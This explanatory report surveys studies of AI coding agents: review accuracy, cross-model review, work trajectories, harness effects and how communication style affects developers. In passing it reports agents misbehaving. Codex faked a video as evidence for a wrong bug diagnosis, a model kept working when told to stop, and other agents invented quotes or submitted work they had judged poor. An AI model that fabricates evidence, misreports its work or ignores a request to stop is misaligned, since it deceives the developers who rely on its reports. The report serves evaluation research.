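| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 of 55 | 2 of 35 | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 of 55 | 4 of 35 | $0.008 |

At high effort the larger models did better, but only three wrong patches separated Opus from Haiku. Effort mattered more. Haiku at high effort caught nine more wrong patches than Opus at low effort, for less than a fifth of the cost. None of the models would make a dependable gate, since each still accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. (Some of those acceptances may have been right: for 32 of the 55 patches, the original issue may not have required what the stricter test checked.)

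Opus 5.5 rejected only 2 of 35 correct patches in Shen and colleagues' study, yet it never approved Darling's sound pull request. Differences between the prompts may explain this. Shen and colleagues told the reviewer to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. Darling asked for a review covering "anti-patterns and correctness problems," which gives a model many more grounds to object. A team may therefore be able to adjust how strict a model is by changing the prompt.

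### How closely do the two rankings match?

A proper comparison would run the same versions of many models on both a coding test and a review test. No one appears to have done this for current models. The studies in this section allow only two smaller comparisons of this kind, each between one Claude model and one OpenAI model.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 competitive programming problems. Each model wrote solutions alone, then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version. These are the shares of problems solved:

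| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Opus was better at both writing and reviewing code. The final program was more likely to be correct when Opus reviewed the draft, regardless of which model wrote it.

The other pair is Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Opus leads by 58 to 53 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. It also leads on Darling's test if naming all the planted problems is what counts, but Astra leads if the verdict is. (Darling ran Astra at medium effort, and the index score is for a higher setting.)

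At best, the better coder was also the better reviewer in both pairs of models. That would happen by chance one time in four if the two abilities were unrelated. With so few models, the rankings can't show how closely coding and reviewing are correlated.

The harness adds more uncertainty. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 25.1% on AACR-Bench in the team's own harness, built mostly at Alibaba, and 11.6% in Claude Code. At DoorDash, the harness changed which model led. Working alone, GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 45.0% (weighted by severity) and Opus 4.8 had 33.0%. With Kimi K2.6 as its scout, Opus rose to 58.9%, while GPT-5.5 fell to about 32% with either scout DoorDash tried. Opus 4.8 led the coding benchmark FrontierCode in June, so DoorDash's results could support either answer, depending on the harness.

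*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on a related task, searching a whole codebase for bugs, and checked their findings against 2,457 bugs that maintainers later fixed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored an F1 of 10.5% for $73, slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, which scored 10.2% for $1,185. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the best published scores for agentic coding that September, although those scores are hard to compare. It scored 7.4% in *PROBE*, though Paina and colleagues ran it in OpenAI's harness.

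A panel of AI judges confirmed about 85% of a sample of the findings as real bugs, so the low figures don't mean that most findings were wrong. The share was lower for Muse Spark and two other models, at between 64% and 73%. Stronger models and models at higher effort settings found more bugs mostly by reporting more findings, and precision hardly changed.

Remembering a fix can raise a coding score, but it doesn't seem to help with reviewing. Given only each issue's text, Opus 5.5 reproduced 67% of the new lines in the official Django fixes that Shen and colleagues used. Yet it accepted 71% of the wrong patches in reviews that drew on a remembered fix, compared with 46% in the other reviews. The cause is uncertain, because those patches may have been harder to judge, and Opus itself classified which reviews had relied on memory.

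### Does it help if another company's model reviews the code?

Some teams have one company's model write code and another's review it, hoping the two will make different mistakes. CodeRabbit recommends separating the two jobs, though it has a commercial interest in customers doing so. It compares the separation to a common rule in security audits that whoever writes a change shouldn't also approve it.

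In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, the effect of review depended on which model did the reviewing. When Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, it fixed 26 failing programs and broke 5 working ones. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's drafts, it fixed 3 and broke 13. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working solution with a different method that failed.

Most of the improvement in GPT-5.5's drafts came from having it review its own work. Self-review added 12.9 percentage points, and using Opus, another company's model, as the reviewer instead added another 5.2, or six problems out of 116. That extra gain may have come from Opus being better at solving these problems, since the reviewer could solve the problem again. Opus alone solved more problems than any combination that began with a GPT-5.5 draft, and cost about half as much as having Opus review such a draft. The problems were short, self-contained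 exercises, so the result may not carry over to a large codebase.

Adding a separate reviewer doesn't always help either. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), programs written by one model solved 77% of problems from the same benchmark after one separate reviewer checked them, and 75% after two did. Both figures were within noise of the result without review.

Shakhabov (2026), in *Autonomous Code Review*, tested the idea on real projects in November 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 took turns as writer and reviewer on 12 past GitHub issues. Each model worked on each issue twice in each role, for 48 runs in total. The reviewer commented on the patch, and the writer could then revise it. Hidden tests checked the patch before and after review. Review didn't change the result in any of the 40 runs that finished, as 4 passed both times and 36 failed both times.

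The study is too small to show that such reviews are useless. Repeated runs on one issue aren't independent, so the evidence is closer to 12 cases than to 40. If review fixed one failing patch in ten, 12 independent attempts would still show no fixes 28% of the time. Reviewers also had few working patches to break, since only four runs passed and those came from two issues.

The conditions also made it unlikely that a reviewer would fix a failing patch. For nine of the 12 issues, the writer received only the title, and none of those runs passed. A reviewer can't do much for a patch written without a description of the problem. The reviewer had a single turn and no tools, so it couldn't open another file or run a test. Eight runs ended early, six of them with OpenAI's model as the writer, which could have skewed the comparison.

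Shakhabov claims only that no change appeared in these runs. A review could have made the code clearer or safer without changing the test results. No model reviewed work by another model from its own company, so even if the results had improved, the study couldn't have shown that using a different company's model was the reason.

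## Do models with similar scores plan and carry out work differently?

Two models with almost the same score can work very differently, even in the same harness. One may search longer before it edits, run three times as many tests, or stop without checking anything. Some of this behavior comes from the model and some from the harness or the effort setting. Experiments that change one of these at a time can partly separate their effects.

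### Finding the plan in the log

For a coding agent, planning means deciding how much to read before editing, which steps to take, how much of the code to change, when to check the work and when to stop. The agent may write down some of these decisions, but most are visible only in its actions. The harness logs every action, such as opening a file or running a test, and researchers call the log of a whole run a trajectory.

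Suppose an agent has to add the discount codes to the online shop's checkout. It searches the code for "price", reads four files, edits the pricing module and runs a test, which fails. It edits the module again and reruns the test, which passes. Then it reviews its diff and submits. Five of its ten actions before submitting were searching or reading, so its exploration share is 50%. Its first edit was the sixth action, and it took one more action between passing the test and submitting.

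| Part of planning | What to count |
|---|---|
| Reading first | Actions before the first edit, and the exploration share |
| Proposing steps | Times the agent writes or updates a list of steps |
| Setting the scope | Files and lines changed, compared with a known solution |
| Checking | Test runs, and whether a test passed after the last edit |
| Stopping | Actions after the last edit or passing test |

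*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) treats updating a plan as its own type of action. But Claude Code and Codex have built-in instructions for models to keep to-do lists during long tasks, so the number of written plans partly reflects the harness. It also doesn't measure whether the plans were any good. The number of files an agent reads is similarly ambiguous, because an agent may read twenty files out of care or because it is lost.

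### JetBrains' profiles of tied models

JetBrains' *From Leaderboards to Model Profiles* (2026) starts with two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, that solved the same number of tasks on one of the company's private benchmarks. Both ran in Junie, a coding agent that JetBrains sells. Opus averaged 184 steps and $2.79 per run, while Gemini averaged 271 steps and $1.24.

The company's engineers then compared the two models on 523 tasks from four sets. They recorded whether the tests passed, how many steps each run took and how much it cost. AI models judged the patches and how each agent had worked, relying heavily on one reference solution per task. A wider comparison added GPT-5.5 and a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, on the 522 tasks that all four models shared.

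| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 51.1% | 51.5% | 48.6% |
| Runs with moderate or severe hallucination | 24.7% | 33.7% | 37.3% |
| Runs with a clearly redundant patch | 6.3% | 13.2% | 15.3% |
| Runs with no executable check | 23.6% | 0% | Fewer than Opus |

The Gemini column covers 523 tasks, and the others cover 522. Hallucination here includes relying on functions, file paths or dependencies that the agent had never verified. An executable check means running something, such as a test, to see whether the change works.

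Opus and GPT-5.5 also cost within a cent of each other per run, so neither score nor price would help a buyer choose. Opus wrote tidier patches with fewer invented details, which saves a reviewer time. GPT-5.5 always ran a check before it finished.

The gap in tasks solved between Opus and Gemini could easily be luck. Opus solved 53 tasks that Gemini missed, and the totals imply that Gemini solved about 40 that Opus missed. The gap in hallucination is much too large to be luck. JetBrains found Opus better at tracing an ambiguous fault to its cause, but Opus sometimes stopped once it had a test that reproduced the bug, or missed a second place that needed the same fix. Gemini was better at running checks and using the results, but it often kept searching after it had reached the right code, and some of its patches included unrelated changes.

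Opus solved 68 of the 123 tasks on which it ran no check (55%), compared with about 50% of the others. Skipping checks doesn't seem to have greatly reduced the number of tasks it solved, though it may have skipped them mostly on easy tasks. A developer would still have to run the code to tell which unchecked patches are correct, and the score doesn't include that work.

JetBrains warns against using these profiles to describe the models outside Junie. The judges may also have marked down valid solutions that differed from the reference, so the figures for hallucination and redundancy are less certain than the number of runs without a check, which anyone with the logs could verify.

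The best profile for a team depends on its largest expense. Qwen solved only 38.9% of the tasks, but each run cost 3% as much as one with GPT-5.5. A team with good automated tests could afford many failed runs at that price. If a senior engineer has to read every patch, Opus's tidiness is probably worth more than Qwen's low price.

### Sixty near-ties

Four models are a small sample. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golev (2026), of the cloud computing company Nebius, analysed 143,209 trajectories from 117 models. They found 60 pairs of models that ran in the same harness and differed by at most one percentage point in the share of tasks they solved.

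All 60 pairs differed on at least two of six measures of working style, and 58 differed on at least three. The measures included the number of actions, the exploration share and the number of test runs. Agents also vary from one run to the next, so the researchers split each agent's repeated runs in half and compared the halves. The halves differed on three or more measures only 0.8% of the time.

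The measures are somewhat rough. Software sorted the actions by type using fixed rules, and its labels matched those of a panel of AI models for 82.4% of a sample of 500 actions. That is probably good enough to compare totals over many runs, but not to diagnose a single run.

Models with equal totals may have solved different tasks, which could account for some of the differences in style. But large differences remained on three tasks that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved in all five runs. On one of them, Opus averaged 67.2 actions and Sol 11.6. Sol may have read just as much code, since it opened as many as 800 lines with a single command while Opus made many narrow searches. On another task, Opus averaged 9.2 test runs and Sol 3.6. In the runs that the researchers reproduce, Opus ran the relevant tests, then the project's whole test suite, then looked for stray changes, while Sol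 stopped after one targeted test passed.

The researchers chose these tasks to illustrate contrasts. Across 110 tasks, Opus averaged 47.6 actions and Sol averaged 12.8. Opus ran at high effort and Sol at medium, which probably explains part of that gap.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, compared 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified and found that those that waited longer before their first edit tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.68). Agents that spent more of their time on checks also tended to do better (0.50), though one agent solved 78.5% of the tasks with almost no checking. These correlations don't prove that making a model read more would help, because stronger models may simply read more and also solve more tasks.

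They also found that the agents barely adapted to the job. Whether an agent started editing at once or read first, it did the same on small and large fixes. So a team could learn a good deal about an agent's habits from a few dozen runs, at least on similar work. Most of the models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may adapt better.

### Which tools does the agent choose?

Plans also include choices that tests can't measure. If a developer asks for a way to search an online shop's products, an agent might sign the team up for a paid search service or use the search built into the shop's database. Both could pass every test, but the team may have to work with the agent's choice for years.

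*What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026), a study for the research group Amplifying, compared which tools Claude Code and Codex choose. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3 answered the same open-ended prompts about five projects, three times each. No prompt named a tool. The 1,470 responses covered 12 categories, such as search, rate limiting and text messages.

The two agents had the same favourite in seven of the twelve categories, and in six of those seven it was to write custom code instead of adopting a product. Their favourites differed in the other five categories. For running JavaScript, Claude Code recommended Bun in 63% of its responses and Codex in 13%. For text messages and notifications, Claude Code chose Twilio 59% of the time and Codex 25%. Codex chose Statsig for 27% of the requests about feature flags, which let a team switch features on for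 only some users. Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 28% of its answers but never made it the main recommendation.

Anthropic owns Bun and OpenAI owns Statsig. Ong says this doesn't show deliberate steering, since the models may have seen different amounts of documentation in training. The Bun figures also come from only 30 responses per agent, which were repeated runs of about ten combinations of prompt and project.

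The model and the harness changed together, so the study doesn't show which one caused the differences. This matters less to someone who buys the two as one product. A team with firm preferences could probably remove much of the difference by listing its approved tools in the agent's instructions.

### Two engineers' accounts

Logs don't record what an agent is like to work with. Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, calls GPT-6 Astra incredibly impressive in *Astra for Coding* (2026), but writes that he doesn't yet know how to use it for real software engineering. He asked Astra to build a version of Python with virtual threads and different rules for variables, and let it organise the work itself, with helper agents and no supervision.

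He switched it off after 35 hours. By then it had added a net 75,000 lines of code, at a cost of about $1,200, and he considered none of the code valuable. Its first tasks were numbered 1, 2 and 3, but later ones had names like "8b2c2b3." In his earlier experiments of this kind, models usually stopped sooner and left something imperfect but readable.

Ronacher also disliked how Astra edited files. Instead of using the harness's editing tool, it often wrote dense Python scripts to replace pieces of text, which made the changes nearly impossible to follow as they happened. Astra then committed tests and C code to the project in the same dense style. He has since had similar trouble with Astra in ordinary programming and now reviews its work more closely.

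In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu describes asking Codex, running an early GPT-5 model, to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex named several wrong changes. When Luu asked for proof of its latest answer, it produced a convincing video of the feature working before that change and failing after it. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result.

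The next change Codex named was the right one. Luu thought the exercise had still saved him a lot of time, and he began using agents more.

Luu is fairly comfortable shipping large amounts of code that nobody has read, provided the testing is thorough enough. His decade at Centaur helps explain this, since the hardware company didn't review code by default and relied on about 1,000 machines constantly generating and running tests. Ronacher wants code that a person can understand, so an agent that writes ugly code but passes demanding tests might suit Luu and be useless to Ronacher.

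Neither account shows how much of the behavior came from the model rather than the task or the user. Ronacher gave a new model an unusually large and strange project with no supervision, and he acknowledges that prompting it this way was "stupid." He compares it with earlier models by relying on his memory of other projects. Luu describes one investigation with one agent, so another model might have faked the same video. Lambert's impressions of Claude and Codex don't isolate the model's effect either. To do that, each writer would have had to give several models the same tasks more than once, preferably without knowing which model was which. The accounts do suggest habits to look for, such as bypassing the editing tool, and some of these can be counted.

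### How much of this is the harness?

The harness's built-in instructions and tools may produce most of these habits, whichever model it runs. In February 2026, METR tested a related idea by comparing Claude Code and Codex with its own simpler harnesses. It measured the length of task that a model could complete half the time with each harness.

The specialised harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, made no significant difference to METR's results. METR resampled those results many times. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a plain loop of actions and results in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's harness in only 14.5%. Giving Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result.

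METR's measure depends only on whether each run succeeds. A run with ten actions and a run with sixty count the same if both reach the right answer, so the two harnesses could have produced very different styles without affecting the result. METR noticed that Opus, in Claude Code, once followed a four-step plan to the end, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway. It also noticed that GPT-5, in Codex, sometimes finished by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. But METR gives no matching counts of these behaviours for its own harnesses, so we can't tell whether Claude Code and Codex caused them.

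Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, held the model fixed more systematically. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated identical runs to measure how much results vary by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as running the same agent again. Changing the model altered the outcome of 26%.

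They also measured how much two runs overlapped in the files they edited, dividing the number of files both runs edited by the number either edited. The overlap was 0.80 when they repeated a run, 0.79 when they changed the harness and 0.74 when they changed the model. So changing the model affected which files the agents edited more than changing the harness did, although the difference was small.

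A harness can still matter a lot for a particular model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower than that of the other two harnesses, apparently because it doesn't prompt a model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested models with very little room for their conversation history. Shortening old results and responding when the agent got stuck raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169.

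*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) provides the best evidence that harnesses shape style. It tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Success rates differed by 8 points at most, but both models failed in ways that depended on the harness. They sometimes accepted a plausible but wrong solution in OpenHands (6 and 8 times), but never in Goose or OpenCode, according to the researchers' classification. OpenCode also used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Some of the contrast reflects the settings, since OpenCode had no turn limit and the others stopped at 40 turns.

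Badertdinov and Golev's data show both influences. The table compares Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort in two harnesses, including a general one that works mainly through typed commands. It also includes GPT-5.5 at medium effort in the general harness.

| | Opus 4.8, general harness | Opus 4.8, Claude Code | GPT-5.5, general harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per run | 33.2 | 39.8 | 24.2 |
| Actions that read files | 25.8% | 23.9% | 26.4% |
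| Actions that inspect the agent's own changes | 3.9% | 1.3% | 8.5% |
| File reads that use a command to print selected lines | 61.0% | 2.8% | 87.4% |
| Edits made with Python scripts | 4.3% | 0.3% | 69.0% |

The harness largely determined how Opus opened files, because Claude Code has its own tool for that. GPT-5.5's Python scripts seem to come more from the model itself, since it still used them for 54.6% of its edits in Codex, which has an editing tool. This fits Ronacher's complaint that Astra, a later OpenAI model, wrote odd Python both in Codex and in another harness called Pi, although in Pi it mostly used the editing tool.

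The effort setting can matter as much as the model or the harness. GPT-5.5 took 24.2 actions per run at medium effort, well below Opus 4.8 in the same harness, and 43.4 at extra high, well above it. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 inspected its changes after the last edit in 12.7% of runs at low effort and 66.8% at extra high. A team that finds an agent too hasty could therefore try a higher setting before switching models. However, how often tests were run hardly changed, so a team that wants more testing would probably have to ask for it.

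## Does the way a model communicates change how useful it is?

The way a model words its answers can change whether people complete a task with its help. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked people to find a building on a map with the help of a chatbot. 76% found it with a friendly version and 62% with a terse one, although both versions ran on the same model. People are also poor judges of which style helps them. In code review, wording seems to matter less than whether a comment is right and fits the project.

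### One defect, two comments

Suppose two AI reviewers both notice that the online shop subtracts discounts after it adds tax. The first writes: "The order of operations in the total may lead to unexpected results in some cases. Consider revisiting this logic." The second writes: "The discount comes off after tax. On a £100 basket with a £20 code and 20% tax, the customer pays £100 instead of £96. Subtract the discount first."

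With the first comment, the code's author has to work out which operations the reviewer means, think of a case that goes wrong and try it. She may instead decide that the comment isn't useful and close it. With the second, she can check one sum, move one line and turn the example into a test. The precise comment saves time even if it's wrong, because she can immediately reply that, for example, the law requires the shop to tax the full price.

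A lenient model judge could match both comments to the same entry in an answer key. The two reviewers would then get the same recall, but the author would have a much easier time with the second.

Precision is only one part of communication:

| Part | How it could change the result |
|---|---|
| Length | The author may skip a long comment, or miss the sentence that matters |
| Clarity | The author either knows what to change or has to investigate |
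| Stated confidence | The author can check the doubtful comments first, if the stated doubts are accurate |
| Asking when a request is unclear | One question can prevent a whole patch built on a wrong guess |
| Reporting what was done | The reviewer knows which checks someone still has to run |

### Experiments on people working with models

Testing a model alone can't show these effects, because nobody has to read and use the answer. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to finish as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, while the others had one of seven models, as either a chat assistant or an autocomplete tool. The models couldn't see the task descriptions, so the programmers had to explain what they wanted.

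Programmers without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. Those using GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less, while those using CodeLlama-7b, the weakest model, took 10 seconds more. No model significantly increased the number of tasks that people finished. People generally worked faster with models that had higher benchmark scores, but the gains in speed were not proportional to the gains in score. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than the 7b version on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and people using it were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

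These comparisons changed the whole model, so they don't show how much of the difference came from communication. The programmers' complaints suggest that some of it did. They disliked reading long explanations when they wanted code, and one suggested that the assistant ask about ambiguous requests instead of making assumptions.

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested models alone and people using those models on the same 396 questions about mathematics, physics and moral judgement. The people in the main study were 650 online workers who earned a bonus for each correct answer. Alone, GPT-4o was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. When people used the models, the gap was 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and 5 points if they tried the question themselves first.

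Part of the reason is that people don't usually use a model the way a benchmark does. Someone more or less copied out the question, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of conversations. Chang and colleagues also looked at more than 300 conversations in which the person ended up with the wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o had got right in all 50 solo attempts. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in just 36% of these conversations. People had often asked a slightly different question or left out something essential. A model that asked about what was missing might have helped some of them reach the right answer, but the study didn't test that.

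The map experiment comes closer to isolating style, because Derner and colleagues kept the model (GPT-4.1) and the route the same. The measured difference was 14 points, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 24. Besides sounding warm, the friendly version repeated instructions when people seemed confused and sometimes mentioned landmarks. That extra help may explain the result better than politeness does.

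A third group, which got plain written directions and no chatbot, did best. Someone fixing a known defect may likewise be better off with one clear instruction than with a pleasant conversation.

### Which review comments do developers act on?

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined 54,713 comments that Copilot, Cursor and Codex left on pull requests in 341 Python projects. They counted a comment as useful if a person marked it as resolved or said they had dealt with it.

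Developers acted on 75.5% of the comments that included a ready-made code change and 64.6% of those that didn't. The gap was slightly wider for functional defects alone (74.4% against 61.3%), so trivial comments about names and documentation can't explain all of it, even if AI reviewers write out the fix mainly in those comments.

Length made less difference. The median comment that developers acted on had 356 characters, compared with 405 for comments they didn't act on. For functional defects, the medians were 480 and 634. Clarity scores, which a model assigned, had the same median in both groups. All these features together only weakly predicted whether developers would act on a comment. Given one comment of each kind, the researchers' statistical model would identify the one developers acted on about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

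Better wording wouldn't have persuaded developers to accept most of the review comments they rejected. In 114 of 470 discussions of comments still marked unresolved, developers had accepted the comment without closing it. The most common other replies were that the code was meant to be that way (112) and that the comment was wrong (67).

Developers resolved 72.9% of Copilot's comments and 54.8% of Codex's, but this doesn't show that Copilot communicates better. Most of the resolved Codex comments were about functional defects, while many of the resolved Copilot comments were about documentation or alternative approaches. Developers probably agree to easier requests more often. They can also mark a comment as resolved without changing anything.

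Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, used a model to judge whether code had changed in response to review comments. Across more than 22,000 comments from 16 AI review tools, comments led to changes more often when they were concise, included code snippets, or came from tools that point to a specific block of changed lines. The most popular tool in the study reviews a whole file and posts its comment at the end of that file's changes, so the developer has to work out which lines the comment refers to.

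AI reviewers also write less readable comments than people do. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports scores of 67.2 to 72.8 for human comments and 43.0 to 43.9 for AI comments on a reading-ease scale, where higher is easier. The scores differed little between Copilot, CodeRabbit, Claude Code and Greptile, so they would not help a buyer choose between those four.

Teams can sometimes fix a model's communication style themselves. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 26% of developers reported telling their AI reviewer to adjust the length, tone or format of its comments.

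### Sounding sure

A code author may respond differently to "this will crash" than to "this may crash if the basket is empty, but I haven't run it." From the second comment, the author can see what to check. The hedging helps only if the reviewer is less reliable when it sounds less sure.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) tested how the wording of a model's explanations affects people judging its answers. People trusted confident explanations more than hesitant ones, which is reasonable if the confidence is justified. But longer explanations also made people more confident in the answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A long review comment could therefore persuade a code author to make a bad change.

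In an experiment reported in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), developers trusted the system more when it gave fuller explanations. They also took longest with the fullest ones, although the differences in time were not statistically significant. Whether more trust is good or harmful depends on whether the reviewer is right, so a vendor's report that users trust its tool is little evidence of the quality of the reviews.

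### Asking before starting

A developer who asks a coding agent to "add discount codes to the checkout" hasn't said whether a customer can combine two codes. If the agent guesses, it may write a tidy patch that passes its tests but that the developer has to throw away. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, call the usual result a "clarification spiral," in which the agent starts work on a wrong assumption, the user rejects the work and explains more, and the agent then misunderstands something else.

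*Ambig-SWE* (2025) tests models on a version of SWE-bench Verified whose task descriptions lack important information. When the models interacted with the user about an incomplete description, they got useful information and performed up to 74% better than without interaction. But they had trouble telling incomplete descriptions from complete ones, so they often didn't recognise that they needed more information.

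*ClarEval* (2026) makes coding problems unclear by removing the goal, leaving out constraints or replacing exact terms with vague ones, but its prompt tells the agent to ask questions if anything is ambiguous. A good result might show that a model asks sensible questions when told to, but not that it would ask them when a developer hasn't thought to request it.

*ICAE-Bench* (2026) points out that most tests of this kind cover a single function or a fix to existing code. It has agents build whole projects instead, where a missing requirement can affect the architecture and a wrong guess takes far more work to undo. But asking questions also takes the developer's time, and answering eight of them about a two-line fix would take longer than writing it.

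### Saying what was done

Developers use an agent's final message to decide what to check. JetBrains found that Claude Opus 4.7 ran no executable check in almost a quarter of its runs. Unless the final message mentions the missing check, the developer may not know to run the tests, and she may merge the patch if she reads "everything works".

Wang and colleagues suggest measuring how easily people can check an agent's work by asking them whether it is correct and counting how often they are right. If an agent's patch breaks refunds and four out of ten developers approve it after reading its summary, the score for that patch is 60%. An agent could solve fewer tasks than another but score higher on this measure by making its mistakes easy to spot. Wang and colleagues also warn that tests the agent wrote itself aren't independent evidence. Dan Luu encountered an extreme example of evidence that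 made checking harder when Codex faked a video of a bug.

Their paper argues for this kind of measurement but doesn't carry it out, and there seem to be few experiments on how a report's honesty or completeness affects developers' decisions. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) looked at the descriptions agents write for their pull requests. Reviewers' engagement and tone, merge rates, and the time to a decision all differed between agents. However, the agents may have worked on different kinds of tasks in different projects, so the descriptions may not be the cause of these differences.

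### When people prefer what doesn't help

If people reliably preferred the style that helped them most, a buyer could identify that style by asking them. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested whether people's preferences match what helps them, using 126 people and 300 mathematics and trivia questions. For each question, people saw two step-by-step plans written by AI models and chose the one they thought would help them more. They then had to follow one of the two, picked at random.

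The plan that most people preferred was also the more helpful one for 52% of the mathematics questions and 56% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. People followed each plan only about seven times on average, so chance partly determined which plan counted as more helpful, which pulls these figures towards 50%. But Balepur and colleagues also found that individuals were about as fast and accurate with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen.

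Small differences in wording could mislead people. For a question about the director Andrew Stanton's notable works, one plan used the phrase "major films" and the other "biggest box office hit." People preferred the second plan, but five of them typed its phrase into the search tool and landed on an irrelevant page. Accuracy was 67% with the second plan and 100% with the first. People also preferred shorter plans, which helped with trivia but not with mathematics.

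Similarly, programmers in RealHumanEval who used CodeLlama-34b finished tasks faster than those who used the smaller CodeLlama-7b, but rated their model as less helpful. They also accepted fewer of its autocomplete suggestions, 5% compared with 9%. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that irrelevant suggestions and slow chat replies put people off, although the chat delay of about five seconds didn't noticeably slow people's work.

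In *Style Over Substance* (2025), raters scored answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. But preferences aren't always misleading; in the map experiment, the friendly chatbot was both better liked and more successful. A team can't tell whether preferences are misleading unless it also measures the work.

### Taking length out of the vote

Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of visitors, who see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang of LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, published *Does style matter? Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low when people's experience suggested otherwise, and explained their correction, called style control.

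The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength and chooses the strengths that best explain who won each vote. Style control adds a term for style. With length as the only style feature, it looks like this:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + w × (length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and higher values mean A is more likely to win. The regression uses all the votes to estimate the strengths and w, the effect of length, at the same time. Dividing by the total length makes the difference relative, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a large gap and 520 against 500 as a tiny one.

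As an invented example, suppose two models are equally strong, A writes 600 tokens, B writes 200, and w is 0.8. The length term is 0.8 × 400 ÷ 800 = 0.4, which gives A a 60% chance of winning. The ordinary ranking would count A's extra wins as strength, but style control adjusts for length and ranks the models as equals. The real version also has terms for headers, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect.

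With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. On hard prompts, it tied for first with the latest version of ChatGPT's GPT-4o. This gives some support to the users who thought the ranking undervalued Claude.

The correction can also go too far. If a longer answer wins because it explains its reasoning and is therefore more useful, the regression would still attribute part of that win to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that randomised trials would be needed to settle it. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extends the method to emoji and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time. Even with these adjustments, votes do not measure finished work.

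### What a product review records

Product reviewers often notice how well a model communicates before anyone has measured it. In *Vibe Check*, Parrott and Shipper (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 for about a week at Every, a media company that also makes software. They had found the first Fable extremely powerful but slow and hard to understand. Fable 5.1 "speaks English like a normal person," and in his first message to colleagues, Shipper said he could actually understand it. Parrott also measured its writing, which read at a lower grade level than Claude Opus 5's or GPT-5.6 Sol's.

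They also recorded faults. Fable 5.1 wrote 1,288 words when asked for 1,000, and pulled 43 quotes when asked for eight to 12. In one check, five of 27 quotes weren't in the source. At the highest effort setting, it kept working when Shipper asked it to stop and explain. A model can therefore be easy to read and still be long-winded, inaccurate or hard to interrupt, so it makes sense to judge these qualities separately.

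Other people can reproduce the word counts, but the impression of clarity comes from a small team that uses AI all day. The review also doesn't measure whether clearer explanations helped anyone finish work sooner or catch more mistakes.

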